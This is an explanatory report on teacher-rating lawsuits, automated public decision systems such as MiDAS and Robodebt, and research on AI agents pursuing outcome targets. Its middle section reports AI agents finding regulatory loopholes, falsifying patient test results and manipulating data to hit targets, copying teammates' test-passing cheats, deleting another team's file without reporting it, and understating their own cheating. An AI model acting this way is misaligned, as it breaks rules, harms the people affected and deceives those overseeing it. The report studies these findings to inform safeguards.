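NEPC's *New Mexico Loses Major Education Finance Lawsuit* explains that a preliminary order suspended the consequences of teachers' ratings until the state could prove that the system was reliable, valid, fair and uniform. Of the rulings in these cases, this one came closest to making a government show that its measure worked before acting on it. In Albuquerque, the order paused measures affecting more than 1,500 teachers with low ratings, according to NM Political Report's *APS halts teacher punishments tied to test scores*.

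Houston has gone back to paying teachers for performance. After the state took over the district in 2023, the new superintendent, Mike Miles, introduced an evaluation system that would base pay largely on test scores and classroom performance. The union sued, saying the district had approved the system without the input from teachers and school committees that state law required. A judge temporarily blocked the system, as KVIA and Houston Landing reported.

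In 2025, Texas funded raises of $2,500 or $5,000 for experienced teachers, depending on their years of service. Houston instead offered merit-based raises of $250 to $2,500, according to Defender Network's *Houston ISD teacher pay dispute*. In a statement quoted in Community Impact's *Teachers union sues Houston ISD over alleged misuse of teacher pay raise* (2025), the district defended performance pay by saying that teacher effectiveness is the most important factor in student achievement.

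A judge refused to intervene that July because the law had not yet taken effect, Texas Scorecard reports. Later that year, another judge barred the district from putting the money into merit pay but did not require it to pay by seniority. Districts with state-approved evaluation systems can claim an exemption, but Houston did not yet have that approval, according to Texas AFT's *Houston Federation of Teachers Secures Court Victory in Pay-for-Performance Dispute*. The union's arguments in 2023 and 2025 concerned how the district had adopted its rules and spent state money, and did not depend on whether the evaluations were accurate.

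Reviews of individual cases can still turn up mistakes. In September 2026, Romero reported in *Teacher alleges Houston ISD fired her for reporting testing irregularities* that the state education commissioner had found many errors in the evidence for one Houston teacher's termination.

### Why judges asked about checking

Judges are better able to decide whether someone had a fair chance to contest a score than whether the regression behind it is sound. McDonough wrote that he had neither the educational background nor the time to propose a replacement for New York's model. The rulings also depended on what the teachers stood to lose. Houston's teachers could lose their jobs, while Taylor and Trout had lost bonuses, and losing a bonus did not give them a constitutional right to a hearing.

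The Houston ruling focused on whether teachers could check their scores. A district could therefore satisfy it with a poor measure by releasing its code and data (with students' names removed), but not with an accurate measure that nobody could check. If the scores had a reliability of 0.35, every teacher could reproduce their own score, though most of the variation in scores would still be due to chance. Access to the data would help a teacher find a wrong test result, but it would not remove luck or the bias from how students are assigned to teachers.

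The lawsuits also can't show how often the scores were wrong. Nobody knows how many of Houston's scores SAS miscalculated, because nobody outside the company could check them. Unions have good reason to choose sympathetic plaintiffs, so we can learn little about the typical teacher from cases like Lederman's. The states' victories are weak evidence that the scores helped students, because a policy can pass the rational-basis test without helping anyone. A settlement may reflect legal costs as much as the strength of either side's case.

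### When the decision is a general rule

The right to a hearing mainly covers disputed facts about a particular person. In the controllers' case, the judges quoted a legal treatise that calls these "adjudicative facts." Whether Banks had used cocaine was an adjudicative fact, unlike the policy question of whether air traffic controllers should be drug-free.

The Supreme Court made this distinction in two tax cases from Colorado. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for the paving of a street, based on how much each property benefited, and the Court held that they had a right to argue their cases in person. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent. The Court held that no individual hearing was necessary, because it was impractical to hear everyone affected by such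 a broad rule, and they were protected by their power over those who made it.

Suppose an AI system moves a district's cutoff for dismissal from the bottom 3 percent of teachers to the bottom 5 percent. A tenured teacher at the 4th percentile would lose her job because of that change. She could demand a hearing on whether her score was correct, but this would not help her if the score was accurate. She would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing on whether 5 percent is a better cutoff than 3 percent.

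A teacher could challenge the rule itself as irrational, but she would probably lose. The district could say that the system predicts higher test scores under the new cutoff, which would be a conceivable reason for the rule even if the prediction came from a lucky year or confounded records. Where state law allows the test used in Lederman, the district might have to explain its decision, and that could be difficult if it had only the system's forecast.

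A rule may also be hard to distinguish from an individual decision. An AI could produce a rule for eighth-grade math teachers in small schools whose scores fell two years in a row after a change of principal, and only one teacher in the district might fit it. A judge could reasonably treat that as a decision about her. Frequent changes to a rule could raise a separate problem of vagueness. Smith rejected the vagueness claim partly because Houston's teachers knew what could make them lose their jobs, but teachers might not know that if software revised the standard during the school year.

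Judges defer to general rules largely because voters can replace the officials who make them. That reason is weaker if a school board lets software rewrite the dismissal rule every few months, since voters may not know which version harmed a teacher or whether any official chose it. None of these lawsuits decided whether a board may let software make that choice. The challenges in New Mexico and in Houston after 2023 relied on state laws that set requirements for evaluations and for how districts adopt them. Teachers might have more success with such claims, because they can enforce these laws even when the Constitution gives them no right to a hearing on the rule.

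## What experiments show about AI systems given outcome targets

The lawsuits over teacher ratings did not settle whether a school board may let software choose its dismissal rule. Experiments can show how such software behaves before anyone relies on it. In some, an AI sets the rules, as a district does. In others, people judge an AI by a score, as districts judge teachers. The second kind has produced much more evidence.

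### AI that sets the rules

The best-known early experiment is the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce published in 2020. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses for money, while an AI planner set their income tax. Both the workers and the planner learned through reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The planner's reward combined equality and productivity, and its taxes scored 16 percent higher on this measure than the alternatives, including a standard formula from economics.

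The workers could respond to a tax by working less, specializing in a different trade or shifting income between tax periods, and they learned to shift income to lower their bills. The planner therefore had to deal with some gaming during training, which an AI trained on past school records would not. But the workers could not hide income, emigrate or vote. When people recruited online played a simplified version, the AI's tax did only about as well as the economists' formula on the same measure.

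The LLM Economist, a 2025 project, replaced the workers with up to 100 language models, each playing a person with traits drawn from US census statistics. These models chose how much to work, and in one version they could also vote. The planner, also a language model, found taxes that produced more total welfare than the standard formula. Real workers might not respond the same way. Simulated people can also game a rule only in the ways the simulation's designers allow. If simulated principals could only encourage better teaching, an AI would never learn from them that real principals may move weak teachers into untested grades.

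Some research on AI decision-makers does not study how people respond to the decisions. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) gave a language model a written policy and 300 invented banking cases. When they reordered the facts and softened the language about risk, the model changed its decision in a third of cases. It still did so in 26 percent after they added fixed rules that it could not override. Nobody in the experiment could learn which wording worked, but real loan applicants could, and so could principals describing their teachers to a district's software.

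### Learning to beat 72 sets of rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that has to follow rules and earns rewards for outcomes. It introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated regulatory settings in fields such as finance, health care and immigration. Of these, 32 come from real regulations with loopholes, meaning ways to obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Regulators later closed these loopholes with amendments, which the researchers removed from the settings and kept as an answer key. Another 20 settings contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds, where remembering real laws is less useful.

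The model reads the regulation, its role and the scoring rules, and then writes a plan in ordinary language. The prompt tells it to aim for a high score but does not ask it to find loopholes. A second AI model, the simulator, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences and calculates the score. The first model can't see the list or the rules that determine the consequences. If the plan follows the current regulations, its reward is:

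reward = eligibility + rank

Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. Rank, from 0 to 1, is how the plan's score compares with those of the other valid plans in its group of six. The two are added, so the top plan in a group gets 2 if it sets a record and 1.5 if it doesn't. A plan that breaks a rule gets 0. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards in their group.

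After each round, an AI turns successful exploits into new rules, called patches, which the model must follow from then on. The model gets 60 attempts per setting, with six plans in each of ten rounds.

In the historical settings, the strategies it found matched 61 percent of the real amendments (recall), and 91 percent of its strategies matched at least one amendment (precision). Liu and colleagues also gave the same number of attempts to three methods without reward training.

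| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, planted | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with rewards | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |
| 60 plans with no feedback | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with new patches | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying the best plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |

Reward training added less than the headline result suggests. A copy of the model without this training found 54 percent of the historical loopholes by making 60 attempts at a high score, and it beat the trained model in the invented worlds. Much of the ability therefore existed before the training. The model may have remembered some of the historical loopholes, since they were public, but memory can't easily explain its success in the invented worlds. A district might therefore cause this problem without training a model, just by telling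 an existing one what the district rewards.

There is some evidence that training teaches a general skill. A model trained only on the historical settings did more than 15 percentage points better on both sets of planted loopholes than models trained on those sets directly. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so it is probably partly due to luck.

Recall also doesn't count separate discoveries. In one setting, a single broad plan matched nine of the ten real amendments.

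Common safeguards did little to stop models from exploiting loopholes. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them outright to hack a system, but almost never when asked to maximize a score. Making penalties 20 times larger delayed the first loophole without much reducing the number the model eventually found. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes. Four other models trained in the same way reached recalls of 46 to 52 percent, so the behavior is not limited to one model.

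### Patching without an end

Liu and colleagues extended five historical settings from 10 rounds to 100 to see whether patching would eventually produce a stable set of rules. The model kept finding new loopholes, 12 to 65 per setting, while the AI that wrote the patches added 12 to 58 rules. Many patches banned the visible features of a plan without fixing the underlying weakness, and later plans often exploited the same weakness in language that sounded more compliant.

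The patches made exploitation less rewarding but didn't end the search for it. In three of the five settings, the highest score came in the first 15 rounds, and in four, no plan passed in the last round. One AI model wrote all the patches, and human drafters might have fixed the underlying weaknesses more often. The experiment also didn't measure how much dozens of extra rules would burden honest people, such as teachers who would have to follow rules written to stop a few colleagues.

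### Checking the simulator and the judge

The same AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged whether a strategy matched a real amendment. Liu and colleagues checked parts of this work against human judgment. Two people independently reviewed 100 pairs of strategies and amendments and agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The AI judge agreed with the final human answer on 93 pairs, and its errors included both false matches and missed matches.

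Other reviewers checked the simulator's translation of 64 plans into actions and accepted it as correct in 90 percent of their judgments. Both reviewers accepted the translation for 74 percent of the plans in which the simulator had recorded at least one action, so many rewards could have been wrong.

High scores might also come from quirks of the simulator instead of weaknesses in the regulations. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked the model which of two plans would score higher. It was right 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. They take this as evidence that the model wasn't exploiting the simulator. The evidence is weak, because rewards can push a model toward plans that the simulator overrates even if the model can't predict the simulator's scores.

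None of these checks shows whether the simulated consequences would happen in reality. The match with real amendments is some evidence that they would, because regulators had thought those loopholes worth closing. But a judge can reject a clever reading of a rule, and an official can investigate someone whose results look too good. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their findings as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of real damage.

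### Searching for loopholes on purpose

Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the same kind of search to test a rule before it takes effect. A district could give a model its draft evaluation policy and ask for 60 ways to raise a school's measured growth. This would follow Manheim's advice to imagine how people could game a measure before introducing it. Asking a model also avoids the risk that a principal would leave out a favorite trick to protect it.

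The 91 percent precision would not carry over to a new policy, because there would be no list of later amendments to check against. An AI judge rated the feasibility of the trained model's strategies at about 2.8 out of 4 in the historical settings and about 2 in the others. People who know how schools work would have to sort the real threats from the implausible ones. Finding no loopholes would not prove that a policy is safe, since the search missed almost 40 percent of the loopholes that regulators had already found.

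### Agents with a number to reach

Other experiments test models in simulated jobs without training them further. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an AI agent has a performance target and rules it must not break. In one, the agent recruits patients for a medical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One agent reached the target by labeling the other 25 patients' test results as data-entry errors and overwriting them, much as staff in Atlanta overwrote students' answers.

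A later version of the benchmark covers 12 models, most of them from 2026. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 percent for most models. These rates come from scenarios built to create a conflict, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Four AI models judged the runs, and no person checked their verdicts. In 96.5 percent of runs, at least three of the four agreed on whether there was a violation.

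One version of each scenario ordered the agent to achieve the result, and the other only described the target and why it mattered. Across all the models, agents broke the rules in about 34 percent of runs with the order and 29 percent without it. A district that avoids saying "whatever it takes" may therefore reduce rule-breaking only a little if the target itself is clear.

The setting seemed to matter more. Agents preparing a journal paper manipulated data in 67 percent of runs, compared with 4.5 percent for agents doing nearly the same task for a grant renewal. Each group had only about two dozen runs, but the difference suggests that an agent that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

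Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 models that committed violations rated at least 82 percent of their violations unethical.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and can see each other's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to get past a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

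These two groups formed naturally, so agents that saw cheats may also have had problems that invited more cheating. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid placed cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |

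Seeing one accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the 94 percent figure, often cheated here even without an example. Vaid traced much of its early cheating to a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. The agents seem to have read the description of the check as permission to do no more than pass it.

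An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. Seeing an accepted cheat had less effect when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen one and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent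 for agents that had not seen one. A new agent with only the earlier agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time.

The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, of which 16,129 were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Adding copies makes the estimate for that model more precise but shows little about other models, just as testing more students in a class doesn't remove the effect of a fire alarm during the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

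### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat. It gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent, which happens to equal the highest rate in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

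The low rates are the best evidence that developers can control this behavior. The most capable models are among those that cheat least, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of giving a capable system a target. Wang and Huang's theorem about reward hacking doesn't contradict this, because the loss it predicts can be very small. Cheating rates also differ widely among Google's models, with 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

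But a model that rarely cheats on one test may cheat more often on another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments but cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Two models' ranking can also reverse between tests. Opus 4.7 did better than GPT-5.5 in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, but it copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by other researchers that Vaid cites.

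Newer models aren't always better. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found lower rates in five and higher rates in four. OpenAI's rate rose from 6 percent for GPT-5.1 to 21 percent for GPT-5.5. Gray Swan's result for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI has since made progress, but the two tests are too different to measure how much.

Harder tests can also reveal cheating that easier ones miss. In cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five leading models took prohibited shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models admitted cheating less than half the time when asked afterwards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the measured cheating rates as minimums because the AI monitor used to detect cheating can miss cases.

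Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) note in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors can be unreliable too. They therefore plant shortcuts in the test and use a program to detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count of shortcuts taken more reliable, but only for the planted ones.

### How AI gaming differs from teachers' gaming

Researchers can rerun an AI while changing only one condition. Vaid changed one label on a cheat, and Li and colleagues changed only the wording of the target. Nobody can give a teacher the same class twice, once with a bonus and once without, so economists had to rely on cutoffs, lotteries and staff changes. A district can also test an AI before it affects any students. The results may still mislead if the test leaves out an important part of the job, or if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

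An AI can also try far more ideas than a school can. A principal might reorganize staff once a year and see the scores months later. In the longest SocioHack runs, the model could write 600 plans for a single setting. Searching takes an AI little effort, and it can't lose a license as a teacher can, so its restraint has to come from its training or from limits on what it can do.

Copies of the same AI tend to share the same flaws. Suppose a district employs 1,000 teachers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of cheating. It can expect about 50 cheaters, and the number will almost certainly be between 25 and 75. If the district instead uses one tutoring program in all 1,000 classrooms, and there is a 5 percent chance that the program has learned to cheat, the expected number of affected classrooms is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

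Shared flaws would also defeat the methods that exposed cheating in schools. The searches for suspicious answers in Chicago and for erasures in Atlanta both needed most classes to be honest so that cheating would stand out. If the same program inflated every class's scores by 5 points, no class would stand out, and the district would see only that average growth had risen.

A flaw shared by every copy of a program can be easier to repair once someone finds it, because a developer can update all the copies at once, while retraining 1,000 teachers takes years. The update may also introduce a new flaw into every copy, so the district would have to repeat its tests with each new version.

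## What has happened when public bodies relied on automated decisions

Automated systems much simpler than current AI have already done harm by repeating the same flaws across every case. Four well-documented examples are a US health-risk algorithm, a dropout-warning system in Wisconsin, an unemployment-fraud system in Michigan and Australia's welfare-debt program, Robodebt. All four predate today's language models. The first two made statistical predictions, while the fraud and debt systems mostly applied fixed rules. They also differed in how much authority they had. Wisconsin's schools could ignore a warning, but Michigan's software could issue a fraud finding and start collecting the money before anyone reviewed the case.

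### Cost in place of illness

The hospital software that Jacobs and Wallach compared with value-added models uses predicted cost to choose patients for programs offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, measured the effect at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm was commercial, but government agencies used similar ones.

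The hospital automatically marked patients for enrollment if their predicted risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of predicted risk, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of predicted risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because of barriers to getting care. An accurate cost forecast therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. The list of inputs would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm did not use race. The researchers found it because they had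 the predictions, costs and medical records, a combination outsiders seldom have.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the enrollment line with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the line who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The widely quoted 46.5 percent figure describes an ideal correction that uses patients' actual health. The researchers also trained three new algorithms to see what a different target could achieve in practice. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

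| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the cost forecast less accurate. Doctors' judgment had a much smaller effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

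The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent on one measure. This is good evidence that changing the target can make a score less biased, but it does not show that patients became healthier, because the study did not test hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from these programs.

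### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores, family income and race. Students with a chance below about 75 percent usually got a "high risk" label, and about 11 percent of all students got the label each year. The state advised schools to attend to these students first but did not require it.

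In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions against the records of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97 percent of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labeled high risk. The system therefore ranked students well, although most of those it labeled high risk still graduated.

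To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk, much as economists had done with teacher ratings in Washington. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. If the central estimate held for every high-risk student, it would mean about 340 more graduates a year, a large benefit, but the true effect could also be zero. The estimate was imprecise even with a decade of statewide data, because only 1,888 students were close enough to the cutoff to be compared.

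Poor follow-up could explain a small effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, reports that the state gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores. The state also collected no systematic data on the help students received, so nobody can tell whether schools failed to act on the warnings or offered help that didn't work.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores at all. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that a student's school and district predict dropping out nearly as well as the full set of student data. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that giving extra help to students in such places would raise graduation rates by as much as targeting individuals. They assume that help works equally well for any student who is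 not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring helps only students on the verge of dropping out, a school would still need to know who those students are. The researchers also warn against applying the result to very different places, such as New York City.

The ranking was also racially biased. Among students whose true chance of graduating on time was 80 percent, white students scored around 0.35 and nonwhite students around 0.6. A counselor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. The state ran the system from 2012 to 2023.

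### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

MiDAS compared the income people reported when they claimed benefits with the earnings employers reported later. It spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over every week of that quarter. If someone earned $2,600 in the first four weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income afterwards, MiDAS would assign $200 to each of the 13 weeks, making every truthful report of zero look false.

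The software then posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), certain answers led to a fraud finding, and so did failing to reply. But MiDAS searched six years of records, and people who had found work long before had no reason to check their old accounts. After a fraud finding, the agency could demand up to four times the original benefits, plus interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

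Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency sometimes collected money from people who had objected in time. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and promptly protested, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency took his tax refund the following June, decided in September that he had been entitled to his benefits, and later returned the money.

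Judges who heard appeals had complained about the agency's evidence, and legal-aid offices had received many calls. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described testimony from an agency lawyer that he had advised against the rules used to decide fraud and that his superiors had not acted on his advice. The director turned off the automatic findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor then concluded that the practice had violated federal rules, which required an investigation and a chance to rebut the charge.

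The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. Critics often quote a figure of 93 percent, reported by the Associated Press (2017), which comes from an earlier review. In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not meant to deceive anyone. The main error was treating a mismatch in the records as proof of intent.

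Investigators had been involved in the other 22,589 findings, and the state reversed 44 percent of those. The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped, because the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases. But their involvement was not a reliable check either, since nearly half of these findings were wrong.

Michigan refunded $20.8 million, and in a court settlement the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) agreed to have trained staff review every potential fraud case, send findings by mail as well as email, and delay collection during appeals. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of due process, and one class action was settled for $20 million in 2024.

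### Averaged income in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut to recover welfare payments going back to 2010. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but tax records gave only annual income. The government divided the annual figure evenly across the year, compared the result with what the person had reported, and calculated a debt from the difference.

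Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives an income of A$500 in all 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the student appears to have been overpaid A$200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, but owes nothing because they earned nothing while claiming benefits.

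Averaging income gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that Australia had amended its welfare laws more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. The method was therefore most likely to produce errors for people who had taken the kind of work the law encouraged.

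LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an account of the official inquiry, reports that one government department received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The inquiry found no evidence that this department shared the advice at the time with the department developing the scheme. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based only on averages until November 2019.

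During a class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the total at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

In 2020, the government settled the class action and reduced to zero every debt that involved averaging. The Federal Court approved the A$112 million settlement in June 2021. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later made 57 recommendations. New evidence from that inquiry led to a June 2026 judgment that replaced the original settlement. In that judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration."

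### Which of the value-added problems recur

The clearest similarity between these cases is that people had difficulty contesting decisions. Appeals resolved only about 7 percent of Michigan's fraud findings from the period, yet the state eventually reversed about 70 percent of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the low appeal rate did not show that the findings were accurate. Houston's teachers knew their scores but could not check them, while many people in Michigan did not learn they had been accused until the deadline to appeal had passed.

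The past medical spending used in the health-risk algorithm reflected how easily people could get care as well as how ill they were, just as a teacher's results can reflect which students the principal assigned.

Chance played a smaller part. Rerunning Robodebt on the same records would have produced the same wrong debts, and adding more people would not have corrected them. In Wisconsin, chance did matter near the cutoff, where students with almost identical scores got different labels.

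There is little sign that the people these systems judged gamed them. A patient can't easily run up medical bills to get a nurse, and Robodebt used old tax records that nobody could change. But criminals exploit automated benefit systems. Gilman cites a federal estimate that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion from US unemployment programs during the pandemic, much of it through stolen identities and automated claims. Agencies need some way to detect this fraud, but a program that flags honest workers because their earnings are uneven does little to stop organized gangs.

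The agencies' results could also look successful while errors accumulated. In Michigan, annual penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. In Australia, about 88 percent of the people with unlawful debts paid at least part of them. An AI designed to maximize recovered money would have rated both methods as successful, because a payment from someone who owes nothing raises the total as much as any other payment. The refunds that could have corrected that assessment came years later. Subtracting successful appeals from the total would have helped only a little, since so few people appealed.

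### Successes get less attention

Courts, journalists and public inquiries investigate automated systems that have hurt people, not software that pays the right benefit every month. The famous failures therefore can't show how often automation fails.

A randomized trial of early-warning systems like Wisconsin's had fairly favorable results. In 2014, the US Department of Education studied 73 schools with about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and randomly assigned about half of them to use such a system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but suspensions and low grade averages had not improved. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says those schools also had fewer failed courses. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, reached similar conclusions.

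The benefit was modest, and neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more of the younger students graduated. But random assignment makes the result more credible than most praise for automated systems. The low stakes probably helped too. A false alarm in one of these schools might lead to an unnecessary meeting between a student and a counselor, while one in Michigan could cost a family its tax refund.

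Public records may also miss failures. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that such governments may resolve errors internally before the public notices. They might also make fewer errors, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

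### How much authority AI has now

People chose the rules in all four cases. A manufacturer decided that its health algorithm should predict cost, and officials approved Michigan's fraud questions and Australia's use of averages. Wisconsin retrained its system every year on newer graduation records, so that system came closest to revising its own rules, but officials had still chosen the cutoff for a high-risk label.

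In more recent examples, AI has taken over work that officials used to do, but has not clearly gained power over policy. Gilman writes that the US Department of Government Efficiency, set up under the second Trump administration, fired federal workers and replaced them with AI to detect fraud. Detecting a suspicious payment is a narrower power than stopping it, although Michigan's experience shows how easily an agency can connect the two. Since 2017, however, Michigan law has required a person to take part in unemployment-fraud findings.

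In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts. Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. The decree appointing the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. It was not clear from the appointment alone which contracts, if any, Diella would award without an official's approval.

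The deployed systems in these examples apply rules or rank people. None of them changes public policy without human approval to improve a measured outcome, so they provide only indirect evidence about software that would write the rules.

Human approval can still become a formality. Niu argues that officials may keep the right to decide while AI systems select the records, rank the options and draft the decisions. For example, a minister might choose the winning bid and sign the contract but see only the three bids that an AI ranked highest.

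## Which safeguards carry over to AI systems

Human approval alone can be a weak safeguard, as when a minister sees only the three bids that an AI ranked highest. Districts, statisticians and courts tried other safeguards during the disputes over value-added scores, and the evidence for several of them is better.

### The profession's conditions

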